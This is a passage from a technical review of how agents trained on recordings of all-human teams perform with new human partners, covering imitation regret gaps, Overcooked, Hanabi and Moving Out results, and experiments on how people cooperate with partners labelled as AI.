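Let Jᵢ(σ) be player i's expected reward if everyone follows the recommendations σ. Let Jᵢ(σ, φ) be that player's reward if they alone depart from the recommendations in some way φ. Tang and colleagues compare the learned recommendations σ with the expert's recommendations e in two ways:

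value gap = maxᵢ [Jᵢ(e) − Jᵢ(σ)]

regret gap = regret(σ) − regret(e), where regret(σ) = max over i and φ of [Jᵢ(σ, φ) − Jᵢ(σ)].

The value gap is the most that any player loses by following the learned advice instead of the expert's. Regret is the most that any player can gain by ignoring the advice while the others follow it. Tang and colleagues proved that a learner can match the expert exactly in every recorded situation, which makes the value gap zero, and still have a regret gap that grows with the length of the game.

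Their proof uses a game in which two players share all rewards. Following the expert's advice earns them nothing. If the first player ignores the advice at the start, the pair reaches a junction that never appears in the recordings. The expert's advice there would ensure that the first player gained nothing by ignoring it again. The learner has no record of the junction and gives different advice, so the first player can ignore it and lead the pair onto a path worth H − 2 points, where H is the number of steps. In a 50-step game, the expert's regret is 0 and the learner's is 48.

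This is an odd example of a team failure, because the departure earns points for both players. A large regret means that someone has a reason to ignore the advice, but not necessarily that the joint score is lower. The cause of the gap still matters for hybrid teams, because the recordings do not determine what the learner does once a player departs from them.

An invented example shows how the same problem can lower the score. Two people always carry a box through the left door and earn 10 points. A new partner heads for the right door, where the box fits only on its side. A human teammate would see this and help turn the box, and the team would still earn 10. The clone matches the person perfectly on every recorded route, but it has no recordings of the right door, so it keeps the box flat and the team earns nothing. If everyone in the recordings used the left door, nobody can discover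 this difference from them, however many there are.

Tang and colleagues consider two sources of information about how the expert behaves off the usual path. The first is a set of recordings that includes every possible situation at least occasionally. If the rarest situation accounts for a share β of the recorded steps, the upper bound on the regret gap of ordinary cloning is proportional to 1/β, so a situation that takes up one step in a thousand can raise the bound a thousandfold. A method that gives more weight to situations that departures would make common removes this factor. The second source is an expert who can answer questions, as in DAgger, but who must also say what to do after each possible departure by a player.

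Practice alone is not enough for the learner in this setting, because Tang and colleagues assume that it has no access to the players' rewards. An agent with access to its team's payoff could learn by practice how to get through the right door. The setting also differs from a hybrid team because the mediator advises every player, and players depart from the advice for gain. A person in a hybrid team may take the other door out of habit, or because they misread what the agent was about to do.

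### Averaged habits and missing knowledge

Recordings can also mislead a clone in situations that they do contain. One way is by mixing habits that work only separately. Suppose that in half the recorded pairs both people pass on their own left, and in the other half both pass on their own right. Call a step to the left −1 and a step to the right +1. A clone that predicts a single step x and minimises the squared error has an average loss of

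½(x + 1)² + ½(x − 1)² = x² + 1.

The loss is lowest at x = 0, so the clone walks straight at its partner, which nobody in the recordings did.

A clone that gives each side a probability of one half avoids this average, but like the cook who had learned two conventions, it can't tell which one its partner uses. Ahmad and colleagues point out that a single moment isn't enough for an agent to identify how its partner plays, even if it can see the whole situation. Their agent therefore keeps a memory of the game so far.

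Clones also lack information that the recorded people had. Suppose a person always goes to help after a partner has waited for 20 steps, but the clone's input does not include how long the partner has been waiting. The 20 steps are then identical in the clone's input and only the last leads to help, so the clone learns to go with probability 1/20 at every step. Sometimes it arrives immediately and interrupts a partner who was managing alone. In about 13% of cases it still has not moved after 40 steps. More recordings would only make the estimate of 1/20 more precise.

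A lack of memory also helps to explain why clones get stuck. If an action changes nothing, a clone without memory faces the same situation again, and if it is deterministic, it repeats the action forever. A person remembers that the action has just failed and tries something else. If the clone chooses at random and the action that would free it has a probability of 2%, getting free takes 50 steps on average. This is why it helped when Carroll and colleagues made their stuck clones in Overcooked move at random.

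A polite partner who sees the clone in the way can make matters worse by stopping to wait for it to move, because then nothing changes for either of them. Two people rarely stay stuck like this for long, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get out of it.

### Familiar, unfamiliar and human partners in *Moving Out*

Kang and colleagues' moving game allows a more direct test of how clones cope with new partners. Its 12 maps cover three kinds of cooperation: passing items through narrow gaps, noticing when a partner needs help, and turning large objects together. The researchers divided the recorded students into two groups and fitted separate agents to each group. They then paired agents from the same group, which were familiar with each other's behaviour, and agents from different groups, which were not.

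The table shows the task completion rate. The plain network and the network with memory are simpler clones than the diffusion policy. MAPPO agents learned by practicing with each other for reward, without any recordings.

| Agent | Familiar agent as partner | Unfamiliar agent as partner | Human partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.21 | 0.14 | not tested |
| Network with memory | 0.24 | 0.16 | not tested |
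| Diffusion policy | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| BASS | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| MAPPO | 0.19 | 0.16 | not tested |

Every agent did worse with unfamiliar partners. The completion rate fell by about a third for the two simpler clones, by 21% for the diffusion policy and by 14% for BASS, which picks among human-like actions by predicting their results. But it also fell by 15% for MAPPO, which did not learn from recordings. Some of the clones' decline may therefore come from the general difficulty of playing with an unfamiliar partner rather than from gaps in the recordings.

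The clones' larger problem was that they did badly even with familiar partners. The recorded students had delivered everything, but two diffusion policies fitted to their games completed only about a third of the task. An unfamiliar partner lowered that rate by 0.07. This suggests a clone's own errors can lead it into situations the recordings don't contain, even when its partner behaves as expected.

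Adding memory to a plain network clone raised its completion rate only from 0.21 to 0.24, but the diffusion policy clone, which can represent different habits without averaging them, reached 0.32. Averaging mixed habits may therefore have done more harm than lacking memory, but this evidence is weak because the models also differ in other ways.

The diffusion policy completed more of the task with people than with either kind of agent, probably because people are better players and can make up for some of its mistakes. But the measure of time spent waiting for help with large items was also higher with people, at 0.49, than with familiar agents (0.38) or unfamiliar ones (0.42). A capable person can help the team get more done even while the policy makes them wait.

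Kang and colleagues tried to fill gaps in the recordings by creating new examples. They slightly shifted the partner's position. They also looked for pairs of recordings in which one player began and ended a stretch of movement in nearly the same way, so that they could swap what the partner had done in between. The clone can learn from these examples that the same action can suit different behaviour by a partner, but not how to recover after a serious mistake, because every piece still comes from people who were playing well together.

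In separate tests between agents, the new examples raised the diffusion policy's completion rate only from 0.38 to 0.40. Choosing actions by their predicted results raised it to 0.47, and using both raised it to 0.50. Most of the improvement in these tests therefore came from predicting results rather than from the new examples.

Recording a greater variety of people may be a better way to fill the gaps. The 36 students scored 0.90 on a measure of how widely the recorded movements covered the maps, and a group of four experts scored 0.74. But a larger, more varied group will probably also have more conflicting habits, and a clone that can't distinguish those habits may average them.

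Kang and colleagues also tested agents with objects that had new combinations of properties. The recordings for this test, 720 games by four expert players, might include, for example, small stars and large squares but no large stars. Most participants complained that the diffusion policy reached objects but could not get hold of them. In one example with a large round object, the diffusion policy and the plain network got stuck at an intersection, while BASS finished in about 26 seconds.

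Looking ahead was also less reliable with new objects, because BASS had learned to predict the results of actions from the same recordings. It chose the action it would have chosen with a perfect simulator 62.5% of the time in the original game, but only 48.7% of the time with new objects. When the researchers replaced the learned predictions with the simulator, their measure of how close the objects came to the goal rose from 0.55 to 0.62 with new objects, but only from 0.57 to 0.59 in the original game.

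## How people act differently when a teammate is an agent

In recordings of all-human teams, every player knew their partner was a person. However many situations the recordings cover, they do not show how the same people would play with a machine. An agent fitted to these recordings will suit its new partners only if people treat it roughly as they treated each other.

In the game with two pots, the recorded people went left 70% of the time, so the best reply was to go right every time. Suppose people go left only 40% of the time when their partner is an agent. If the agent goes left with probability q, the expected score is now

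J = 10 × [0.4 × (1 − q) + 0.6 × q] = 4 + 2q.

| Agent | Score if people go left 70% of the time | Score if people go left 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 7 | 4 |
| Exact copy, left 70% of the time | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Always left | 3 | 6 |

The agent that always goes right, which was the best reply to people's old behaviour, now scores less than the copy and slightly less than the 4.2 points that two people score together. If people go left with probability x, this agent scores 10x and the copy scores 7 − 4x, so the copy does better when x is below one half. A better reply to an outdated model of people can therefore do worse than a copy of them. The change in people's behaviour doesn't have to hurt the team, though, since the copy scores 1.2 points more after it.

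Why people change their behavior matters as much as how much they change it. Someone who watches an agent go right every time has good reason to go left more often, which would help. That is a reaction to the agent's behavior. A drop to 40% is more likely if people react to the belief that their teammate is a machine, for instance by assuming that a program always takes the left pot. People accepted swaps more freely in the hybrid games at Aalto, but they had not been told about the agents, so unless they suspected something, they were reacting to the agents' behavior.

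Both reactions can occur even when an agent copies human behavior exactly. According to research reviewed by Tsvetkova and colleagues, people judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than a person's, so a copy that makes only human errors may still lose its partner's trust sooner than a person would. Direct evidence is thin because most experiments on the question used scripted bots, language models or agents trained by self-play, and people may react differently to an agent fitted to all-human data.

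### Telling people that their partner is a machine

Many experiments on belief use the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect, but each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does.

Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had people play this game repeatedly with a person or a bot, and told them, truthfully or falsely, which it was. Bots that passed for human drew more cooperation from their partners than people did, so they evidently did not play like average people. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human-Machine Interactions*, cooperation fell once partners knew they were playing with a bot, and the bots lost their advantage.

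In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) found that participants cooperated less with AI agents than with humans, even though they predicted that both would be equally cooperative. Expecting the machine to defect therefore doesn't explain the difference. Participants also felt guilty about exploiting people but not about exploiting machines.

A trust game from this work shows the temptation to exploit a cooperative partner. The first player can end the game immediately, leaving both players with 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and 100 points for themselves with nothing for the first player. A second player who takes the 100 has already seen the partner cooperate, so fear of being cheated cannot be the motive. The researchers told participants that the AI agent was being developed to reason similarly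 to humans. Each person played only once and saw little of the agent's behavior, so how the researchers built it could hardly affect the result.

People don't cooperate less with AI agents everywhere. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) reran the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared them with 604 people from the earlier American data. The Americans had cooperated less with AI agents than with humans, but the Japanese participants cooperated equally with both and felt much the same about exploiting either. The researchers had predicted that exploitation would appear in Japan too, perhaps to a lesser degree. The two samples came from different online labour markets at different times, so nationality may not fully explain the difference. Still, a designer can't account for people knowing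 that their partner is an AI by subtracting a fixed amount of cooperation from a model of human play.

These games also differ from most teamwork in their incentives. The 2021 experiments found that people cooperated less only where doing so served their selfish interests. In Overcooked, both players share one score, so neither can gain by exploiting the other. The result therefore predicts little harm there and more in a game like Aalto's, where the payoff is partly selfish. If believing that a partner is a machine lowers the score of a team with a fully shared payoff, it probably does so in some other way, such as by changing how closely people watch their partner or how much they correct for it.

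In larger teams, labelling a teammate as a bot can affect how people treat each other. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, told 4,171 participants that their partner was either a bot or a human. Those with a bot cooperated less, both with it and with the human partner they met afterwards. Bots that played tit-for-tat, copying the partner's previous move, encouraged cooperation, whereas uncooperative bots reduced cooperation with later human partners.

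Participants in *Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks* (2025) were also more forgiving of people who had refused to help a bot, giving a token to 22% of them, compared with 16% of those who had refused to help a person. An agent could therefore change how two human teammates cooperate even if it interacts with only one of them.

### The same label on different agents

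Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, varied the agent's instructions while keeping its label the same. The 1,152 participants played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, each with a new partner, after exchanging messages. The researchers instructed the agents, which were language models, to be selfish, cooperative or fair. The fair agents gave slightly more weight to their own gain than to the common gain.

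When people knew they were playing with agents, they cooperated with fair agents about as often as people did with each other (p = 0.3), but less often with selfish agents and with cooperative agents, which almost always kept their word. Some participants seem to have taken advantage of the cooperative agents because they were reliably kind. Across all the agents, people cooperated most when agents occasionally broke promises, as the fair agents did. This is a correlation, however, and the three kinds of agent also differed in other ways.

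Participants agreed to cooperate more often with fair agents than with other people, but they also broke those agreements more often, so the final cooperation rates were similar. An experimenter who recorded only the final choices would have missed this difference.

The main results were the same when the researchers did not say what the partner was, which suggests that the partner's behaviour mattered more than the label. But people may have worked out what it was from the messages. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2026) also left participants to guess, and 94.5% of those with a language-model partner recognised it as an AI. That figure somewhat overstates recognition because it includes people who chose the midpoint of the scale. Even so, withholding the label doesn't ensure that people believe an agent that talks is human.

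### A human expert in the role of a machine

Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025) came closer to ordinary teamwork in *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* by giving everyone a common goal. Three players flew a spacecraft through rings in virtual reality. One steered left and right, one steered up and down, and one controlled the speed. Each had a different view. The score was the number of rings they passed through.

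Ten teams were all-human. Another twelve had two participants and a speed pilot called Alice, which the researchers introduced as a state-of-the-art AI. Alice was an experimenter who knew the task well and spoke in a disguised voice. The study therefore provides evidence about working with a teammate presented as an AI, but no direct evidence about the errors or goals of a fitted agent.

The all-human teams passed more rings. The table gives F, which is larger when the difference between the two kinds of team is large relative to the variation among teams of the same kind.

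| Games compared | F(1, 20) | p |
|---|---|---|
| All | 23.278 | 0.0001 |
| Easy rings | 0.619 | 0.4406 |
| Intermediate rings | 5.721 | 0.0267 |
| Hard rings | 4.395 | 0.0490 |
| First session | 2.723 | 0.1145 |
| Second session | 11.263 | 0.0031 |
| Third session | 14.349 | 0.0012 |
| No talking allowed | 13.257 | 0.0016 |

People who flew with Alice used their own controls much more than people in all-human teams did, although Alice used the speed control about as often as human pilots did (p = 0.74). Qin and colleagues suggest that the participants were compensating for what they saw as Alice's shortcomings, and that this disturbed the team's coordination. The participants also had wider pupils and blinked more, which the researchers interpret as signs of higher arousal and either lower engagement or a heavier mental load.

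The teams with Alice also talked less, but that can't be the main reason for their lower score, because the gap was just as clear when nobody was allowed to talk. Distrust doesn't explain the gap well either. People rated Alice below human speed pilots after the first session and about equal to them after the third, while the all-human teams stayed ahead.

Qin and colleagues conclude that an AI teammate does more harm when the task is difficult, but the structure of the flights offers a simpler explanation. Each flight had five easy rings, then five intermediate ones, then five hard ones, and it ended as soon as the team struck or missed a ring. Suppose one team passes any ring with probability 0.95 and another with probability 0.93. They reach the hard rings in about 60% and 48% of flights respectively, so a small, constant difference between teams produces a larger gap later in the flight.

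The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of believing that a teammate is an agent. In the all-human teams, a beginner controlled the speed, while in the other teams an expert did, using a monitor and keyboard instead of a headset. An expert might choose speeds at which beginners find it hard to steer, and a count of button presses wouldn't reveal this. The researchers could have controlled for these differences by having the same expert fly with other beginners as an acknowledged human, but they did not.

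The teams were not assigned at random either, since the all-human teams took part in an earlier phase. The analysis also excluded 13 of the 23 all-human teams (five because someone missed a session and eight because of technical faults), but only one of the 13 teams with Alice. If the excluded all-human teams were weaker, leaving them out raised the all-human average. The gap is large enough to take seriously, but we can't say how much of it came from the word "AI".

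### Practice with a partner that stays the same

People learn during a session, and how much the team improves may depend on whether the partner learns too. McDonald and Gonzalez (2026), in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, had people play 20 rounds in Overcooked's Cramped Room, either with another person or with an agent. The agent had trained by self-play, without human data, and did not change during the session. People paired with the agent first saw a simulated waiting room, as if another player were joining.

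The 18 human pairs improved steadily, while the 23 human-agent pairs showed no significant change. Over time, the people in the human-agent pairs delivered a larger share of the dishes themselves, but this had no visible effect on the total.

McDonald and Gonzalez's explanation is that the agent could do most of the job alone, so its partner's learning had little effect on the score. Human pairs had to work out a joint routine from scratch. The difference may also arise because both members of a human pair could adjust, while only one member of a human-agent pair could. These results come from a demonstration of new software, and the researchers recruited the two groups separately, so the groups may also have differed in other ways.

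If the pattern holds more widely, the length of a session can determine whether a hybrid team appears to fail. A skilled agent may put its team ahead in the first round, but two people who keep improving can eventually catch up. A clone would have a further disadvantage because the recordings it is trained on mix early and late rounds, so it copies players at every stage of learning but doesn't learn itself.

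Ju and Aral's experiment shows that people can also change their behaviour in ways that suit an agent partner. They randomly assigned 2,234 people to make advertisements with either another person or an agent that used the language model GPT-4o. The agent worked from instructions and a view of the shared screen, not from recordings of earlier pairs. It could chat, write, edit and choose images, but only people could submit an advertisement.

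People paired with an agent sent 56% more messages than people paired with a human, and they made 73% fewer text edits themselves. More of their messages were about the task and fewer were about feelings or getting along. Friendly talk went with higher output in human pairs but not in pairs with an agent, so it may have been sensible to spend less time on it with an agent. The link between friendly talk and output is an association, since the researchers assigned partners at random but not conversation styles.

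People working with an agent reportedly made 50% more advertisements per worker than people in human pairs. But a human pair has two workers, so it made more per team. From the published totals, a human pair made about 7.7 advertisements and a person with an agent made about 5.8. Raters scored the hybrid teams' text 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale, and their images 0.14 points lower.

### Bots that help by making odd moves

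In Shirado and Christakis's game, where neighbours need different colours, the partly random bots helped people by making moves that people rarely make.

Suppose players can choose from three colours and two neighbours are both red. Each also has a blue neighbour and a green neighbour, so neither can change colour without creating another conflict. If one of the blue neighbours is a bot and happens to switch, the red player beside it can turn blue. The bot may have created another conflict, but the group is no longer stuck.

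Tsvetkova and colleagues report that bots whose behavior was slightly random shortened the time to a solution when they held central positions in the network, especially when solutions were hard to find. The bots also reduced conflicts between people who were not directly connected to a bot. This happened even when participants knew they were playing with machines, so that knowledge doesn't always harm coordination.

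The result fits a wider pattern that *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) describes in research on group problem-solving. Groups do better on hard problems if they keep exploring instead of settling early on the best answer so far. A bot that makes random moves keeps some exploration going, whereas a bot that faithfully copies people who settle too early would also settle too early.

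### When people leave the work to the agents

A reliable agent can give people a reason to do less. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2024) simulated this in *The art of compensation*, with no human participants. Adaptive players stand in for people and tend to imitate whoever is earning more. The agents contribute with a fixed probability p and never adapt.

Players form groups of six, and each starts with an endowment of 1. Contributing costs 0.1. If at least three players contribute, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, everyone loses it all with probability r.

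One example is a group of three adaptive players and three agents, with r = 0.9. In the model's formula, the agents in a group either all contribute or all hold back. If two of the adaptive players contribute, the third player's contribution matters only when the agents hold back, which happens with probability 1 − p, so it is worth r(1 − p) on average. With p = 0.5 that is 0.45, well above the cost of 0.1. With p = 0.95 it is 0.045, which is below the cost, so the player does better by keeping the money.

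If all three adaptive players then stop contributing, the group reaches its target 95% of the time instead of always. But each of them is better off, with an expected payoff of 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.955, compared with 0.9 when they all contributed.

In the simulations, when the risk was high and the three agents were unreliable, the adaptive players contributed more, which often allowed the group to succeed. As the agents became more reliable, the players cut their contributions too early, and the success rate fell until the agents' contributions were enough on their own. At high risk, groups with cooperative agents did worse than groups of six adaptive players. At low risk, when adaptive players had little reason to contribute, agents generally improved the success rate.

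The model's players respond only to earnings, so belief plays no part. Behavior alone can therefore cause a shortfall, even when every agent is helpful. Terrucha and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with real people that fits this account. Groups of three people and three agents succeeded no more often than all-human groups, even though the agents had done well before. The people in the mixed groups earned more on average.

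The effect of adding agents also depends on the comparison group. Replacing four of six adaptive players with agents lowered success at high risk if the agents seldom contributed. But adding the same four agents to a pair of adaptive players always helped, as long as the agents contributed at least occasionally, because two players alone can never supply the three contributions needed.

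## Training that uses human data without copying it

Recordings of all-human teams show which conventions people follow, how skilled they are and how much they differ, though not how they will treat a machine. A designer can use this information without training the agent to repeat what the recorded people did. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues trained an agent to play well with a model that imitated the recorded people, so the agent learned from the recordings only through its practice partner. Later methods use recordings to limit how far an agent strays from human play, or to create varied practice partners. Some researchers collect new recordings of teams that include the agent.

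### Self-play held close to human play

An agent that plays only with copies of itself can settle on any private code that works between them, and then confuse people who don't know the code. One remedy is to train the agent for reward but penalise it for departing from a clone. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* uses the loss

L = (1 − λ)·L_RL + λ·KL(clone‖agent),

where L_RL is an ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, which falls as the score improves, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. The KL term, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the agent's choices differ from the clone's. If the clone takes action a with probability c(a) and the agent takes it with probability π(a), then

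KL(clone‖agent) = Σₐ c(a) · log[c(a)/π(a)].

This is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. It is infinite if the agent never takes an action that the clone sometimes takes.

At λ = 1 the reward disappears from the loss, and the agent remains a clone. Training becomes ordinary self-play starting from a clone at λ = 0, because the penalty disappears. To see what happens in between, suppose that the partner in the pot game goes left 70% of the time, as the recorded people did, and that L_RL is the negative expected score.

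| λ | Agent's chance of going left | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 6.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 5.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 4.2 |

The effect of a given λ depends on the size of the rewards. If choosing different pots earned 100 points instead of 10, the agent would move further from the clone at the same λ.

Staying close to human habits only lowers the score in this game, because the recorded people played badly and their habits carried no information. Where people use their moves to communicate, an agent that abandons their habits may become impossible to understand.

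### A hundred thousand games of Hanabi

In Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own. They build five coloured stacks in order from 1 to 5 and have a limited supply of hints about colours and numbers. A perfect game scores 25, and a team that makes three mistakes scores zero. Experienced players on the website hanab.live share written conventions that give hints more than their literal meaning, such as which card a hint refers to when it touches several. An agent that follows different conventions can play the wrong card even if every hint was true.

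The challenge's four human proxies were built from 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games collected from this website. They were first fitted as clones with a memory of the game so far, then trained further in self-play with the combined loss.

The extra training helped mostly by preventing games that ended with a score of zero. When paired with copies of themselves, the two-player clones averaged 19 to 20 points and the proxies about 23. The three-player clones averaged only 5 to 7 points because about 71% of their games ended at zero. The three-player proxies averaged 21, and only 0.3% of their games ended at zero. However, the proxies predicted human moves slightly less accurately than the clones. Accuracy fell from 67% to 63% with two players and from 51% to 44% with three.

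To see how much the penalty matters, the researchers trained eight two-player agents from the same clone, each with a different λ. The table shows six of them. Each agent played 5,000 games with a copy of itself.

| λ | Perfect games | Games with a score of zero | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 143 | 0 | 33% |
| 0.01 | 247 | 0 | 43% |
| 0.13 | 1,599 | 0 | 61% |
| 0.20 | 1,821 | 0 | 63% |
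| 0.30 | 1,564 | 3 | 66% |
| 0.70 | 1,166 | 113 | 67% |

The agent with λ = 0.13 had the highest average score, 23.42. At λ = 0.70 the agent kept more of the clone's fatal errors. The agents with λ = 0 and λ = 0.01 both scored well above the clone in self-play, but did badly when the clone was their partner. A designer could not have told from the self-play scores that these two agents had drifted away from human conventions.

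The clones had learned the conventions better than their low scores suggest. One three-player clone averaged 7.2 points with copies of itself but 18.9 with two proxies. The score of an agent trained from the same clone without the penalty rose only from 4.0 to 6.9 when it joined two proxies. Competent partners probably kept the clone in situations like those in the recordings.

Other researchers who enter the challenge receive only 3,079 games, 1,858 with two players and 1,221 with three. Their agents then play 1,000 games with the proxies in each format. The challenge began with a set of baseline agents, including these:

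| Agent | Human games used in training | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | None | 21.0 | Not tested |
| Reply to a clone | Released games | 19.4 | 11.9 |
| Self-play held close to a clone | Released games | 12.8 | 14.0 |
| Plain self-play | None | 10.2 | 6.3 |
| Clone | Released games | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Reply to a clone | All games | 22.6 | 18.8 |
| Human proxies, paired with each other | All games | 22.8 | 20.9 |

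Off-belief learning trains an agent to interpret its partner's earlier moves as if the partner had chosen them at random. The agent then takes a hint to mean only the facts it states, and further rounds of training build conventions on these literal meanings. With two players, off-belief learning beat every method that used the released games. The early-2025 language model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 9.9 with two players and 14.6 with three when its prompt explained the conventions, but it played only 100 games.

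The penalty worked less well here than it did in building the proxies, because the clone it relied on was much weaker. Keeping an agent close to a poor clone also preserves some of the clone's faults. When all the recorded games were available, even an agent trained simply as a best response to a clone scored within 0.2 points of the two-player proxies. The small number of recordings therefore seems to have been a bigger obstacle than the choice of method.

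The baselines also show criterion mismatch. Of those trained on the released two-player games, the clone predicted human moves best, with a prediction loss of 0.86, but had the lowest score. The agent trained to respond to a clone had a loss of 10.8 and scored more than nine times as much. However, much of the clone's shortfall is due to copying errors, since at least half of its games ended with a score of zero.

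No people played in these tests, and scores with proxies are an imperfect measure of how well an agent works with people. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) had already tested a related method with people in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*. They first improved a clone by letting it search ahead while staying close to human play. They then trained an agent to reply to the improved clone, again with a penalty for straying from human play, and let the agent search ahead during games. With human partners of mixed skill and no practice together, the agent did better than human experts in the same role. In a second experiment, experts scored higher in repeated games with this agent than with one trained as a plain reply to a clone.

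The combined loss corrects errors that plain cloning leaves, especially in situations missing from the recordings, and it includes the score in training. But in Hanabi, the payoff was the same in the recordings and the tests. If the payoff changes, a designer can put the new one into L_RL, but the KL term still pulls the agent towards behaviour that suited the old one. If an Aalto agent had been trained this way to earn points, the KL term would still have pushed it to leave clusters of six as readily as people did in 2017, and a larger λ would have pushed it harder.

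### Practising with a crowd

An agent that trains with a single model cloned from human play prepares for only one simulated person. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse, McKee and colleagues instead trained an agent with many simulated partners in the game Overcooked, using no recordings of human play.

Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages. The researchers first trained 32 agents by self-play from different random starting points, so that the agents could settle on different conventions. They kept three versions of each one: untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained. They then trained a final agent with these 96 partners, whose behaviour no longer changed. If hᵢ is the behaviour of partner i, the final agent maximises

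(1/96) Σᵢ J(π, hᵢ).

Because the partners can't adapt, the final agent has to learn to fit in with all of them.

The less skilled partners were essential. When paired with a human proxy, the final agent's team made 10.6 deliveries per game, compared with 4.7 for an agent that had practised only with fully trained partners. When paired with a partner that acted at random, the teams made 8.6 and 1.0 deliveries. The second agent presumably did worse because it had never had to finish a soup by itself.

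Strouse and colleagues also tested the agents with 114 people recruited online. The new agent scored significantly higher than self-play agents and an agent trained with a clone, and people preferred it as a partner. But the researchers recorded only five games per kitchen, far fewer than Carroll and colleagues had, and used half of this data to build the clone. The result shows that training with a large group of simulated partners can work better than training with a clone fitted to a handful of games, but leaves open how it would compare with training with a better clone.

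### Drawing new partners from a model of people

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) later found the opposite order in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, where they tested both approaches with people, along with a method that combines their advantages.

An ordinary clone blends all the recorded players into one. Liang and colleagues' method, GAMMA, gives the clone an additional input z, a list of 16 numbers that describes how a particular player plays. One network, the encoder, estimates z from a recorded game. Another, the decoder, predicts the player's next action from z and the game so far. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

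E[ Σₜ log p(aₜ | z, past) ] − β·KL(q(z|game) ‖ N(0, I)).

The first part is the usual cloning objective with z as an extra input, where p is the probability the decoder gives to the recorded action. The second part, weighted by β, keeps the encoder's estimates q near a standard normal distribution. A designer can later draw a random z from that distribution to get a plausible new partner. Because z can encode the differences between players, the model does not have to average their habits.

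The agent that will play with people then learns by reinforcement learning, with a newly drawn partner in every game, to maximise the average of J(π, h_z) over z. The partner model can be fitted to recorded games between people or between simulated agents. To combine the two, the researchers fit the model to games between simulated agents, adjust it with a small number of human games, and centre the random draws on the values of z that the encoder finds in human play.

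Eighty people played one-minute games with nine kinds of agent, in Counter Circuit or in a harder variant that added tomatoes. The table shows average scores for seven of the agents.

| Practice partners | Counter Circuit | Variant with tomatoes |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play crowd | 26 | 34 |
| Partners drawn from a model of that crowd | 58 | 65 |
| Maximum Entropy Population crowd | 76 | 64 |
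| Partners drawn from a model of that crowd | 81 | 88 |
| One clone of human players | 54 | 85 |
| Partners drawn from a model of human players | 60 | 78 |
| Model of the Maximum Entropy crowd, adjusted with human games | 91 | 93 |

The agent trained with one clone beat the Fictitious Co-Play agent in both kitchens. Differences in resources may explain why this contradicts the 2021 result. Liang and colleagues used a crowd of 24 instead of 96, and had 15 human games for the first kitchen and 38 shorter ones for the second. Neither study shows that simulated crowds are better than human data in general, or the reverse.

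With human recordings alone, drawing partners from a model of human players instead of using one clone did not consistently help. It helped in Counter Circuit (p = 0.01), but the average was lower in the other kitchen. The combined version scored highest in both kitchens. Liang and colleagues put its lead over the strongest earlier methods at 60% and 43%, but the scores they report work out to leads of about 20% and 9%, and the 9% lead was not statistically significant (p = 0.43).

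A model of partners also can't supply a strategy that none of its examples contain. In the kitchen with tomatoes, one of the simulated crowds never learned to use them. Agents trained with partners drawn from a model of that crowd didn't learn to either, and scored only 35 with people, compared with 27 for the crowd itself.

Training against many partners addresses criterion mismatch directly, since the agent learns to raise the joint score with each of them. It also prepares the agent for situations that a single pair of players would never produce. If the payoff changes from R to R′, however, a designer can reward the final agent under R′, but partners based on the old human recordings will still behave as people did under R, so the agent will learn to help people pursue the old goal. Simulated partners can avoid this problem if the designer retrains them under R′, but they will pursue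 whatever payoff the designer enters, including a wrong one.

### Agents that work out how their partner plays

Two newer trials with people used no human recordings in training. Both tested agents that form an estimate of their partner during the game.

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) starts from a model much like GAMMA's, fitted to games between simulated agents. The researchers group the values of z into a small number of types and train an agent that can play a suitable reply to each type. In a game with a new partner, every type predicts the partner's next action. The agent keeps a weight w for each type and updates it after seeing the action a that the partner really took:

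w̃ = w · p(a | type)^η, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1;

new w = (1 − α)·w̃ + α/K.

Here K is the number of types, η sets how fast the weights change, and α is a small share of the weight that the agent spreads over all types. The agent then plays the reply to the type with the largest weight.

The share α matters when people change their minds. Suppose there are two types, one that goes left 80% of the time and one that goes right 80% of the time, and let η = 1. A partner goes left ten times and then switches to going right. If α = 0, the ten left moves bring the odds in favour of the first type to about a million to one, and the agent needs eleven right moves before it considers the second type more likely, compared with three if α = 0.05.

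The researchers recruited 119 people to play three four-minute games each in a version of Overcooked with order deadlines and two recipes. The adaptive agent scored higher than both a GAMMA agent and a plain reply to a simulated crowd (F(2, 166) = 5.76, p = 0.003). Participants also rated it above the plain reply agent for team fluency and trust. The researchers report removing data from inactive participants, and the degrees of freedom imply that the score comparison included about 86 people.

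In simulation, the plain reply agent did better than the adaptive agent in one kitchen, where each player has a fixed set of duties. The researchers suggest that practicing with many ineffective partners in that kitchen gave the adaptive agent too little reward to learn the task properly. They also had to slow the agents down for the games with people, because the game allows ten actions a second and people typically manage three or four.

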